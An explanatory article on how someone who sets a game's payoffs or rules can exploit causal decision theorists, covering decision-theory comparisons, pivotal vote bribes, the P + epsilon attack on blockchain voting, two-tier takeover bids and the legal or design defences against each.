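# How the person who sets the rules of a game can exploit causal decision theorists

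## Causal decision theory and the power to set a game's rules

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, treating as fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to puzzles in which an act is a sign of a good outcome but does not help cause it. CDT is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish signs of an outcome from its causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

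Game theory studies situations in which each person's result depends partly on what other people do. If two players choose at the same moment in separate rooms, neither can influence the other. A causal decision theorist therefore treats the other player's choice as fixed, forms an opinion about what it is, and chooses her best response. Often somebody has decided what the players stand to gain, who moves first and what they know about each other. That person can sometimes arrange the game so that choices that seem sensible for each player lead the group to a result every member would have refused. In the textbook cases, a legislature passes a bill its members dislike, though nobody has paid a bribe, and shareholders all sell their stock for less than a rival bidder had offered.

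The rule-setter is the party who can change a game's payoffs, order of moves, available commitments or presentation before the others choose. A target is an agent whose choice the rule-setter tries to steer. Targets sometimes lose because they follow CDT. In other cases, any self-interested people would have lost, whatever their theory of choice, because they could not sign contracts or did not foresee what would happen.

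### Three theories and a near copy of oneself

To choose between acts, a causal decision theorist lists the possible states of the world, asks how good each act would be in each state, and weights the answers by how likely the states are. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(A & Kᵢ)

Here each Kᵢ is a possible state, P(Kᵢ) is the probability the agent assigns to it, and U(A & Kᵢ) is the utility of doing A in that state, a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. The probability is unconditional, so the agent uses the same P(Kᵢ) for every act she considers.

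That works only if the act has no influence on the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he doesn't study. His mistake is to treat passing as a fixed state when studying would make it more likely. Lewis avoided this mistake by defining each K as a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now.

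Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead uses P(S | A), the probability of each state S given that the agent performs act A, whether or not the act has any influence on S. An evidential decision theorist therefore picks the act that would be the best news. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) puts forward functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both causal decision theory and EDT. An FDT agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which we expect to give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other.

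The theories differ on what to do in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin both know that they reason the same way. They sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Dollars stand in for utility throughout.

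The causal decision theorist assigns some probability p to her twin's cooperating. Cooperation is worth $1,000,000p, and defection is worth $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which equals $1,000,000p + $1,000. Defection is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000.

Suppose the twin is a slightly imperfect copy who makes the same choice 99 times in 100. The evidential decision theorist still cooperates, because cooperation is now worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while defection is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. A functional decision theorist facing an exact twin also cooperates. In her view, both twins are following a single course of reasoning that will produce the same choice for both, so she compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting.

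The disagreement can also be described as one about how to draw the table. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, evidentialists require the states that head the columns to be probabilistically independent of the acts. The columns "my twin matches me" and "my twin differs" meet this requirement because the chance of a match is 99% whichever act the agent chooses. With those columns, even the unconditional formula favours cooperation. A causal decision theorist rejects these columns because, given what the twin is in fact doing, the agent's own act determines whether the two match. Matching is therefore no more a fixed state than passing was for the student.

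Defenders of CDT deny that the twins' poor result refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperating here "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is evidence that the twin cooperates but doesn't cause her to. Whatever the twin does, the agent is $1,000 better off defecting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison relies on cases that cannot arise, since exact twins never choose differently.

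EDT and FDT agree about the twins but disagree about some other correlations. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an evidential decision theorist gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Causal and functional decision theorists both smoke, since the lesion doesn't run or predict anyone's reasoning. To apply FDT, an agent must already have a model of which things depend on her decision procedure, much as a causal decision theorist needs a model of what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is unclear how to define the operation underlying FDT in general.

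### The tools of game theory on one table

The token trade, a smaller prisoner's dilemma from the essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, is enough to show the basic tools. Two players, Red and Green, each hold a token that is worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player. Each decides in isolation whether to give up their token, and a go-between delivers any token a player gives. Red's payoff comes first in each cell.

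| | Green gives | Green keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Red gives** | $200, $200 | $0, $300 |
| **Red keeps** | $300, $0 | $100, $100 |

Keeping is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a player whatever the others do. If Red thinks Green will give with probability p, giving is worth 200p and keeping is worth 300p + 100(1 − p), which is always exactly $100 more.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The only one in this game is for both players to keep. If both keep, a player who switches to giving drops from $100 to nothing. If both give, either could raise their payoff from $200 to $300 by switching to keeping, so mutual giving is not an equilibrium, although both players prefer it to the equilibrium they reach.

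Backward induction solves a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player makes a best choice at each step. Suppose Red now moves first and Green sees the move before choosing. Green does better by keeping, whether Red has given ($300 against $200) or kept ($100 against nothing). Red predicts this and keeps, since giving would yield nothing and keeping yields $100. By the same method, the two also keep in every round if they trade ten times and know that the tenth trade is the last. They keep in the tenth round, so nothing they do in the ninth can affect the tenth. They therefore keep in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first.

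In the token trade, a causal decision theorist needs no view about what the other player will do, but in most games she does. For example, if two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. CDT requires only that each driver choose the best action given her own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the drivers crash even though both followed CDT. Predicting that causal decision theorists will end up in an equilibrium therefore also requires an assumption about what they expect of each other. Several of the best-known manipulations depend on such an assumption, which can be false.

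### Is the player of game theory a causal decision theorist?

Philosophers usually read the standard player in game theory as a causal decision theorist, and the definition of Nash equilibrium supports this reading. To check for an equilibrium, one varies a single player's strategy and holds the others fixed, even when the players think alike. A causal decision theorist likewise holds a twin's choice fixed when comparing her own options. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* says that in game theory one usually assumes the opponent, too, is reasoning by something like CDT.

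In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If each is good at predicting the other, a player who settles on either side then has reason to wish she had settled on the opposite one. She can avoid this regret by flipping her coin, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when both players flip, they are in the game's Nash equilibrium. Harper, in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, used such randomised strategies to apply CDT to strategic reasoning, on the ground that they supply objective chances to which game theorists were already committed.

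The reading is still open to dispute, because for most games the mathematics fits EDT as well as it fits CDT. Many decision theory textbooks never discuss cases like the twins, and the two theories give the same advice when an act is evidence only about what it causes. If a player thinks her choice is no evidence about her opponent's choice, she will keep her token under either theory.

Other critics want to change the mathematics. Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria*, defines an equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on one another, and argues that mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be fully rational. He justifies this causally, so he is not simply siding with EDT. Fourny (2017) drops Nash's assumption that a player can deviate while the others' strategies stay fixed, and asks which outcome survives when players know each other's strategies in every possible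 world. Where such an outcome exists, it is unique, and no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. In symmetric games, it coincides with what Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality. Superrational players in identical positions assume they will choose alike and pick the best common choice, so Red and Green would both give.

One can analyse the manipulations without accepting these proposals about what rational play could be, because the examples rely on Nash equilibrium and backward induction. The causal reading is the natural one for those examples.

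### What the rule-setter controls

A rule-setter can influence play in four ways. The first is to change the payoffs by adding a prize or a penalty. In the token trade, keeping beats giving by exactly $100, so a $101 fine for keeping would make every causal decision theorist give, and no one would ever pay the fine. The second is to set the order of moves, deciding who chooses before whom and who gets to watch, which determines where backward induction starts. The third is commitment, a visible, binding restriction on one's own later choices. A rule-setter who can commit when the targets cannot may be able to make an otherwise empty threat or promise credible. The fourth is to change how the game is presented, which influences which options the targets notice and what they expect of one another, even when the payoffs stay the same.

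None of these is sinister in itself. The $101 fine makes Red and Green richer.

### Where the examples come from

The best-known collection of darker uses of this power is "Game Theory As A Dark Art", a 2012 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on the discussion site LessWrong. It retells three examples from *The Art of Strategy*, a popular book by the economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, and adds three familiar puzzles from elsewhere. The six stories involve a plutocrat's bill in Congress, two corporate takeovers, an auction for a banknote, a pirate crew's treasure and a television game show. Alexander did not claim that all of them would work. He used some to show the absurdity of the economist's imaginary agent who feels neither altruism nor trust, and presented others as things that intelligent people do fall for.

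One of his readers wanted a warning attached because the book assumes that rational agents follow CDT, which the reader thought was false. On that view, the victims are rational only by the standards of a mistaken theory. Other readers objected that the villains can bind themselves to promises and threats while their victims, for no stated reason, cannot. Alexander largely accepted this second objection to the book's examples, and agreed that they read more like parables in which only one side can coordinate and keep its commitments.

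The objections call for different remedies. The targets need another way of reasoning if CDT is at fault, but if the problem is unequal commitment, they need legal help, and changing their decision theory might do nothing for them. Two questions help to identify which is at fault in each tactic.

Agents who take correlated decisions into account can escape only if the correlation is strong enough. Decisions are correlated when they tend to match because the agents reason alike, though neither choice causes the other. Red escapes by giving if Green is her exact copy, but she may not escape if Green is a stranger. If q is the chance that Green does whatever Red does, an evidential decision theorist values giving at 200q and keeping at 100q + 300(1 − q), so she gives only if q is above 75%. This threshold depends on the payoffs, so the person who sets them also determines how alike the targets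 have to be. In the twins' dilemma, where the reward for cooperation is much larger, any q above 50.05% is enough.

Estimating q is hard. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation among philosophers and AI researchers, Nick Beckstead asked how a voter could decide, even in principle, which other voters are similar enough to her to count. Abram Demski suggested asking how strongly their decisions correlate, and then how much that correlation changes if the voter sets aside some of her information, an adjustment he called ad hoc. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni doubts that most of the everyday cases people cite are real examples of such correlation, because once a person knows her own beliefs and motives, her final choice may give her no further evidence about anyone else's.

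Causal decision theorists can avoid this loss if they can sign contracts. Suppose Red and Green can sign an agreement under which anyone who keeps a token forfeits $101, and which takes effect only if both sign. Two causal decision theorists will sign, because signing raises a player's result from $100 to $200 if the other signs and makes no difference if the other refuses. CDT allows them to cooperate because the contract changes what an act causes. DiGiovanni makes a related point about AI systems that can read each other's source code, which could cooperate by making their choices conditional on what they read, without giving up causal reasoning. The twins in their separate rooms can neither sign a contract nor inspect each other, so each ends up with $999,000 less than two evidential or functional decision theorists would each have received.

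## Pivotal bribes: buying a vote at almost no cost

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows how an outsider can get a committee to approve something every member opposes while paying almost nothing. In its example, three neighbours jointly own a green space that a developer wants to buy cheaply and build houses on. Each neighbour would be $100 worse off if the sale went through. They vote simultaneously, two yes votes approve the sale, and without interference all three would vote no.

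The developer makes each neighbour the same offer. She will pay one cent for a yes vote, and she will add $100 if that vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the collective outcome given what the others do. With three voters, a yes vote is pivotal when exactly one of the other two also votes yes. Each neighbour then faces these results:

| Yes votes from the other two | She votes no | She votes yes |
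|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.01 |
| One | $0 | $0.01 |
| Two | −$100 | −$99.99 |

If neither of the others votes yes, the sale fails whatever she does, and voting yes earns her a cent. If exactly one of them votes yes, her own yes makes the sale go through and costs her $100, but the developer pays her $100.01. If both vote yes, the sale goes through and she loses $100 whatever she does, but voting yes still earns her a cent.

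Voting yes is better by exactly one cent in every row, so it is a strictly dominant strategy. A causal decision theorist therefore votes yes however she expects her neighbours to vote. An evidential decision theorist would too, unless she took her own vote as a sign of how the others would vote. All three neighbours vote yes. Nobody is pivotal, because the sale would survive the loss of any one vote, so the developer pays three cents in total. Each neighbour ends up $99.99 worse off. The $100 was an off-path promise, which applies only in circumstances that don't arise if everyone plays as predicted.

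Suppose the neighbours meet the night before and all promise to vote no. Each can still gain a cent by breaking her promise, whether or not she expects the others to keep theirs, so everyone voting yes is still the game's only Nash equilibrium. To avoid this outcome, they would need a contract that changes the payoffs, or future dealings in which they could punish anyone who voted yes. Real neighbours may care more about keeping their word than about a cent. Dal Bó models such feelings separately, by lowering a voter's own payoff from voting yes.

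The cent matters, though. In Dal Bó (2000), an earlier working paper also titled *Bribing Voters*, the developer pays only for pivotal votes. Without the cent, the first and third rows of the table become ties, and voting yes is only weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than voting no and sometimes better. A neighbour who is certain that the other two will vote no loses nothing by also voting no, so the unanimous no is still an equilibrium, and the neighbours might be able to reach it just by talking. Dal Bó points out that a tiny payment for non-pivotal yes votes removes this equilibrium.

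### Larger committees and worse projects

The scheme works on a committee of any size, under any majority rule short of unanimity. In a committee of 101 that needs 51 votes, the developer can make the offer to everybody and pay $1.01. She can also approach only 52 members, win by 52 to 49 and pay 52 cents. If she approached only 51, each of them would be pivotal and she would owe about $5,100. An observer would learn little from the final count, because the same kind of offer can produce a narrow, lopsided or unanimous win.

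The scheme fails if the vote must be unanimous, because every yes vote is then pivotal. The developer would have to pay each of the three neighbours their full $100, and would spend slightly more than $300 in total.

The size of the developer's gain doesn't affect the vote. If the houses would bring her a profit of only $50, the sale still goes through, even though the neighbours lose $300 between them and the four people are $250 worse off in total. In general, the result is inefficient whenever the buyer's gain is smaller than the voters' combined loss. A sole owner facing a $100 loss would have demanded at least $100, so a developer with $50 to gain would have given up. Dal Bó attributes the difference to each member's lack of control. No single neighbour can stop the sale, so none of them can charge for allowing it.

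The neighbours might not believe a developer who stands to gain only $50, because she would owe them $200.02 if exactly two of them voted yes. In the working paper, Dal Bó considers voters who ignore any set of promises that add up to more than the buyer stands to gain. If all the offers are public, she can still succeed at negligible cost, provided that her gain exceeds the combined harm to some pair of voters, which is $200 here. She would therefore like the neighbours to overestimate her profits, whereas an ordinary buyer hides how much she wants the goods.

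It matters less if the developer doesn't know the neighbours' exact losses. If she knows that none of them could lose more than $500, and they trust her to pay, she can promise $500 for a pivotal vote. She expects never to pay it, so promising more than she needs to doesn't raise her expected costs.

Dal Bó suggests that costless capture may help explain the "Tullock paradox", the observation that interest groups often receive political favours worth far more than they spend on influence. He cites American data in which the benefits were around 10,000 times the spending. This fits his model but hardly tests it, because influence could be cheap for many reasons and the ratio doesn't show that anyone made a pivotal offer.

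### What raises the price

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007), the published version of the model, lists as a key condition that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from others. Suppose she can't, perhaps because the offer is too intricate to explain quickly to the people she is bribing. She can still pay for a yes vote regardless of what the others do. Her cheapest safe plan is then to offer two of the neighbours $100.01 each and ignore the third, which costs her $200.02. She pays the same amount if she instead promises two neighbours $100.01 each on condition that the committee approves the sale, since both then want it approved. In a larger committee, she has to compensate a bare majority. Inefficient sales remain possible, because a developer who stands to gain $250 will pay about $200 for a sale that costs the neighbours $300.

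A personal cost of voting yes also raises the price. The voter might have a guilty conscience, or might be a legislator whose constituents will punish her for supporting a bad bill. She bears this cost even when her vote makes no difference, so the buyer can no longer rely on promises she will never have to keep. If the personal cost is c and the harm from approval is still $100, the buyer must spend about

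min{2 × ($100 + c), 3 × c}

The first term is the cost of buying two votes outright. The second is the cost of winning all three votes, where she pays each voter c for voting yes and promises the further $100 only if the vote is pivotal. If c is $20, winning all three costs about $60, while buying two would cost $240. Once c rises above $200, buying only two is cheaper.

Secret ballots help because a buyer who can't see individual votes can't tell which ones were pivotal. In an ordinary election, where voters answer to nobody and c is zero, secrecy raises the price in the three-voter model from almost nothing to about $200. Dal Bó also looked at payments that depend on each side's share of the vote, which is public even when ballots are secret. With more than three voters, he found that some of these schemes cost almost nothing and make a unanimous yes the only equilibrium in which nobody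 randomises. But the schemes can fail if voters do randomise. The buyer would also have to make sure the whole electorate knew every offer, and Dal Bó notes that advertising bribes in newspapers is inconvenient.

Legislators are different because they answer to constituents. Suppose each member of a three-person council values her seat at $20. If votes are public, constituents throw out only those who backed the bad project, and the buyer pays about $60. If votes are secret, constituents see only that the project passed, and in Dal Bó's model they replace the whole council. Every member then loses $120 when it passes, and the buyer has to pay two of them a total of about $240. If each seat were worth $300, capture would cost about $800 either way, but public voting would be preferable because constituents could remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones.

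All this assumes that constituents can recognise a bad project. A buyer may also get around them by making the pivotal offer to whole constituencies, for example by promising public works. Dal Bó thinks governments can do this more easily than ordinary lobbyists.

The committee can also protect itself by changing its own rules. Suppose the neighbours first hold a secret ballot on whether to require unanimity for the sale. They have heard the developer's offers and can see that, under majority rule, each of them will lose $100. Any neighbour whose vote would decide the rule change therefore prefers to make it. Costless capture disappears, but the new price depends on how many of them must agree:

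| Votes needed to switch to unanimity | Approximate cost of buying the sale |
|---|---|
| One | $300 |
| Two | $200 |
| Three | $100 |

The strictest requirement, that all three neighbours agree to the switch, gives the weakest protection, because the developer then has to win over only one of them. She promises that neighbour an extra $100 if the sale later receives all three votes. The neighbour blocks the switch, and the developer gets the other two votes for pennies. If any one neighbour can force the switch, the developer has to compensate everybody, and she will do so only when the sale is worth more to her than it costs them. The first ballot has to be secret, because otherwise she could rig it with pivotal bribes as well.

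Letting anyone demand unanimity gives every member a veto. That is harmless when all the voters have the same interests, as these neighbours do, but in a committee with real disagreements it would also block many good proposals.

Voters who can sign contracts with one another can also make bribery more expensive. In a worked example from 2000, each neighbour who votes no collects a payment from each of the other two. If they set that payment at $100, a neighbour who alone votes yes pays out $200, and the developer would have to spend about $600. Dal Bó suggests that political parties may partly serve the same purpose for legislators, who seldom pay one another for votes.

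### The Evil Plutocrat

Alexander's story of the Evil Plutocrat applies a similar idea to the US Congress. A plutocrat wants a law exempting people like him from tax. Members of Congress put their financial interests ahead of their constituents' wishes, and the constituents hate the bill. The plutocrat announces that if the bill fails, he will donate an enormous sum to whichever party cast the larger percentage of its votes in favour.

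The Democrats would like to vote no together, but if they did, a single Republican yes vote would win the Republicans a fortune in campaign money. The Republicans have the same worry about the Democrats. Each party therefore tries to cast more yes votes than the other, so the bill passes and the plutocrat keeps his money.

The investor Warren Buffett imagined the same offer being used for a better cause. An editorial in the Bangor Daily News quotes his account of an "eccentric billionaire" who wants Congress to pass a strict limit on campaign donations. The billionaire promises that if the bill fails, $1 billion will go to the party that supplied the most votes for it. Buffett predicted that the bill would pass easily, so the billionaire would pay nothing.

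In the first version of Alexander's story, every member of Congress voted for the plutocrat's bill. One of his readers objected that this was not a Nash equilibrium. If everyone else votes yes, the bill will pass by a huge margin whatever one member does, so she can vote no and please her constituents without hurting her party. Every other member can reason the same way, so the unanimous vote isn't stable. The unpopularity of voting yes is the personal cost in Dal Bó's model, and the plutocrat offers nothing to offset it when the vote isn't needed.

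Alexander accepted the point and changed the ending so that only about 51% of each party votes yes. He assumed that the party whips, who enforce discipline, could hold their members to this. The new ending works, for example, in a chamber of 55 Democrats and 46 Republicans, where 51 votes pass a bill. Suppose 28 Democrats (50.9%) and 23 Republicans (50%) vote yes. If the Democrats withdraw one vote, the bill fails, and the Republicans win the money by 50% to 49.1%. If the Republicans withdraw one, the Democrats win it by 50.9% to 47.8%. So neither party withdraws a vote, the bill passes with no votes to spare, and as many members as possible get to vote the way their constituents want.

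The plutocrat has to watch out for ties. Suppose a chamber of 100 has two equal parties and 25 members of each vote yes, so the bill fails by one vote. A party that added a vote would pass a bill it dislikes, and a party that withdrew one would hand the money to its rival, so neither changes its votes. If the plutocrat had promised to split the donation in a tie, he would have to pay the full amount. He could prevent this by announcing that a tie counts as a Republican win, since the Democrats would then supply the missing vote.

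The reader who raised that objection also suggested a much simpler plan, in which the plutocrat tells the majority party that he will give a fortune to its opponents unless the bill passes. As long as the majority believes him, this works without any contest between the parties. This suggests that his advantage comes mostly from being able to commit to an enormous payment.

### Which outcomes cost nothing

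These schemes are examples of a general result in *k-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004). The paper considers an outsider who can't forbid moves or fine anyone. She can only make credible promises to pay the players, with amounts that depend on what everybody does. She assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The k in the title is the amount she ends up paying.

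To bring about a particular outcome, she needs to spend

k = the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by departing from that outcome alone

She can therefore get an outcome for free exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, since no player then gains by changing only their own action. To get one, she promises each player a large reward for playing their part if someone else fails to play theirs. If everyone plays their part, she owes nothing.

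Before the developer arrives, a unanimous yes is already an equilibrium of the three neighbours' game, though a silly one, because if two neighbours vote yes, the third can't change the outcome by voting no. Dal Bó finds five equilibria in the game without bribes and dismisses this one because voting no is weakly dominant. The developer's promises make voting yes weakly dominant instead, so she gets the unanimous yes for free, or for three cents if she wants voting yes to be strictly better.

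The formula also reproduces the other prices. With exactly two yes votes, each of those voters could save $100 by switching, so the price is $200. Under a unanimity rule, all three could save $100, so the price is $300.

In the token trade, where each player gains $100 by keeping her token, an outsider who can only offer rewards would have to spend $200 to get both players to give. The $101 fine achieved this for free because it was a penalty, which Monderer and Tennenholtz do not allow.

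The same power can also help the players. An insurer could promise each of the two drivers on the unmarked road that, if they keep left and the other keeps right, it will more than compensate them for the crash. Keeping left is then dominant for both drivers, so they pass safely and the insurer pays nothing.

### The P + epsilon attack

Some blockchains (shared ledgers with no central operator) need to learn facts about the outside world, such as who won an election. They can ask many token holders to report the answer and reward everyone who agrees with the majority. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, because the truth is the obvious answer to expect from other people. But everyone telling the same lie is also an equilibrium, so an outsider who makes the right promise can bring it about without paying anything.

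*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how to buy votes at almost no cost. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credited the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Voters normally receive a reward, P, for agreeing with the majority. The attacker promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, epsilon, to anyone who reports the lie, but only if the majority reports the truth.

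Take 101 voters, a reward of $10 and an epsilon of $1:

| | Most others report the truth | Most others report the lie |
|---|---|---|
| **She reports the truth** | $10 | $0 |
| **She reports the lie** | $11 | $10 |

Without the attacker's promise, the $11 would be zero. The promise makes lying pay more however most of the others vote. Everybody therefore lies, the lie wins, and the system pays each voter the usual $10, so the attacker owes nothing. In this simple version, the voters don't lose anything either, and the loss falls on whoever relied on the answer. The voters would lose too if the scandal reduced the value of their tokens.

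The attacker can make her promise credible by locking the money in a blockchain program that pays out automatically. She needs to lock up only $550, because the losing side can have at most 50 of the 101 voters and she would owe each of them $11.

One proposed defence makes the attacker pay the bribe. The voters agree that 51 of them will report the truth and 50 will lie. The truth wins, the truthful voters receive $10 each, and the liars collect a total of $550 from the attacker. No voter would gain by switching sides. A truthful voter who switched would make the lie win by one vote and would still receive $10. But the voters would have to decide who gets the better-paid role, and the lie would win if even one of the 51 voted for it by mistake.

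System designers can also require deposits that voters forfeit if they end up in the minority. With a $90 deposit, a voter who lies and ends up in the minority loses the deposit as well as the $10 reward, so the attacker has to promise $101 instead of $11. Her maximum liability rises to $5,050. She still expects to pay nothing, so deposits deter only attackers who can't raise the capital or can't convince voters that they would pay.

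Appeals offer stronger protection. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, lets the losing side take a dispute to successively larger juries, and the attacker would have to extend her offer each time. In the prediction market Augur, a serious dispute can split the whole system into rival versions, one for each answer. Tokens in the version with the false answer may turn out to be worthless, which would make the liars' $10 reward worthless too. Secret ballots would also help, for the reason Dal Bó gives, as long as voters can't prove to the attacker how they voted.

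### When the buyer can pay only for individual votes

According to Dal Bó, if the developer can't tie her payments to what other voters do, she must fully compensate a bare majority. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, find that she can often pay much less if the voters are unsure about one another.

In their example, three members vote by majority rule, and each privately knows how much she would lose if the proposal passed. Scaled to the neighbours' case, each loss is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The buyer publicly offers the same fixed bribe for each yes vote. If several equilibria are possible, the buyer expects the members to settle on the one they would prefer, in which the proposal is most likely to fail, and she wants to be certain of winning even then.

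Suppose the buyer bribes only two of the three members. The third votes no, so if one bribed member votes yes, the other decides the outcome. That member might lose as much as $100 by voting yes, so the buyer has to offer each of the two the full $100 to be sure of their votes, or $200 in total.

Now suppose she bribes all three. A member will accept if the bribe is larger than her loss multiplied by the chance that her vote is pivotal. If the others each vote yes when their own loss is below some cutoff, that chance depends on the cutoff. Write v for the cutoff as a fraction of $100, which is also the probability that a given member votes yes. Exactly one of the other two votes yes with probability 2v(1 − v), so a member right at the cutoff is indifferent when the bribe, as a fraction of $100, equals

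v × 2v(1 − v)

With a $10 bribe, there is an equilibrium in which members with losses below a cutoff of about $26 accept, the rest refuse, and the proposal fails about 83% of the time. In another equilibrium, everybody accepts the $10 because nobody expects to be pivotal, but a cautious buyer can't rely on it.

The expression peaks at 8/27, when v = 2/3. If the buyer offers each member slightly more than this, about $29.63, no cutoff can support a refusal, and the only equilibrium is for everybody to accept. She pays about $89 for three votes, when two would have cost her $200. Each member accepts less because the extra vote makes each one less likely to be pivotal.

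The same reasoning leads buyers to bribe far more people than they need. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that if all bribes are equal and all members follow the same strategy, the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 50% more members than the votes required, or everybody if the committee is too small for that. To win 51 votes in a committee of 101, the buyer would bribe at least 76 members. The more the members' possible losses vary, the more of them she should bribe. If the losses are spread evenly between $0 and $100, as in the example, she should bribe all 101.

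The scheme depends on uncertainty about how much each member would lose. If every member is known to lose exactly $50, offering all three a $25 bribe still allows an equilibrium in which one accepts and two refuse. If either of those two accepted instead, the proposal would pass, and that member would gain $25 but lose $50. To rule out this equilibrium, the buyer has to pay two members $50 each, which is the full compensation that Dal Bó calculated.

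She also has to make her offers publicly. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff 2019), an earlier draft, shows that private offers raise the price in the three-member example back to $200. A member who can't see the other offers will suspect that the buyer approached only as many people as she needed, which would make every vote pivotal. Dal Bó's buyer avoids this problem because her offer makes voting yes dominant whatever the other members have heard.

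The draft opens with the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who tampered with a jury in the early 1960s. According to a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered them surprisingly little and kept going even after one of them had reported him. Louis-Sidois and Musolff think these many small bribes, offered almost openly, fit their model. A simpler explanation is that Hoffa needed only one holdout, since a federal jury has to be unanimous to convict, and he may have approached so many jurors just to be sure of finding one.

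## Unequal offers that stop a group from acting together

The developer in the last section bought votes with large promises she never had to keep. A buyer can also pay some members of a group generously and recover the money from the others. Both are forms of divide and conquer, which means giving members of a group different or conditional incentives so that they fail to act together.

### The two-tier takeover bid

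Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $100 each, and 100 investors own ten apiece. One bidder offers $101 a share, but only if it gets all of them. A raider with only $98,000 offers $105 a share for 500 shares and $90 a share for the rest. If investors sell him more than 500, he spreads the $105 payments evenly among the sellers. He will buy any shares they offer him, whether or not he ends up with control.

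If he receives n shares, and n is at least 500, each seller gets an average price per share of

$90 + $7,500/n

The $7,500 is the extra $15 he pays on each of the first 500 shares. An investor deciding what to do with her ten shares faces these prices:

| Shares the others sell him | She refuses | She sells |
|---|---|---|
| 490 or fewer | $101 at most | $105 |
| 500 | $101 at most | $104.71 |
| 510 or more | $90 | $97.50 to $104.42 |

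In the first row, the raider fails to get a majority whatever she does. In the second, selling him her ten shares gives him control. In the third, he already has control, and any share she doesn't sell him now is worth only the $90 he will pay for it later.

Selling brings at least $3.71 a share more than holding out in every row, so it is strictly dominant, and 100 causal decision theorists will all sell. The raider pays $97,500, an average of $97.50 a share, and has $500 left over. Each investor receives $975 for shares that would have brought her $1,010 if they had all held out for the other bidder. Promising each other to hold out would not have helped them, just as it did not help the three neighbours.

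The scheme depends on the $90 in the third row. Shares the raider hasn't bought must fall in value once he has control. As majority owner, he may be able to make this happen by merging the company into another one he owns and paying the remaining shareholders $90, or by selling its assets to himself at a low price. An investor who sees this coming can't escape by selling on the stock market for $100, because any buyer would face the same problem.

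Suppose the law protects minority shareholders well enough that an unsold share is still worth $100. An investor who expects everyone else to sell will keep her shares, since $100 is better than $97.50. Selling pays only while the average price is above $100, which means while the raider has fewer than 750 shares. He therefore ends up with about 750 shares and pays $75,000 for them, which is their full value rather than a discount. He still gets control, and the investors still don't get the other bidder's extra dollar. If they expected him to improve the company and make unsold shares worth $110, nobody who thought he would win would sell to him.

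### What takeover law removes

Since 1968, American law has required proration: a bidder who wants only some of the shares and is offered too many must buy the same proportion of the shares each seller offers. This stops investors from rushing to sell first, but it wouldn't help here, because the raider already spreads his $105 payments evenly.

In 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court regarded Mesa Petroleum's two-tier bid for the oil company Unocal as coercive and let Unocal fight back by offering to buy its own shares from everyone except Mesa. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, responded the next year with two rules. A bidder must open its offer to all holders of the same class of shares, and it must pay every holder the highest price it pays any of them.

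Under the equal-price rule, the raider could no longer include both $105 and $90 in a single offer. But he could bid $105 for 500 shares and force out the remaining investors at $90 in a later merger, which the rule doesn't cover. Those investors would have to ask a court to appraise their shares, or rely on a clause in the company's charter that guarantees a fair price in the merger.

British rules go further by normally requiring anyone who acquires 30% of a company's votes to offer to buy all the other shares at the highest price they paid in the previous year. The raider would have to offer $105 for every share, so he would need $105,000, but he has only $98,000. European Union law also requires a bid for all the other shares, though each member state sets its own threshold.

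### Exclusive contracts

A seller can keep a competitor out of the market by signing exclusive contracts with only some of its customers. Suppose an incumbent sells to three buyers, and a cheaper rival can cover its costs only if at least two of them are free to switch. Two exclusive contracts are then enough to keep the rival out. If it stays out, each buyer loses 10, and the incumbent gains 8 per buyer, or 24 in total. The buyers lose more than the incumbent gains because high prices also prevent some worthwhile purchases.

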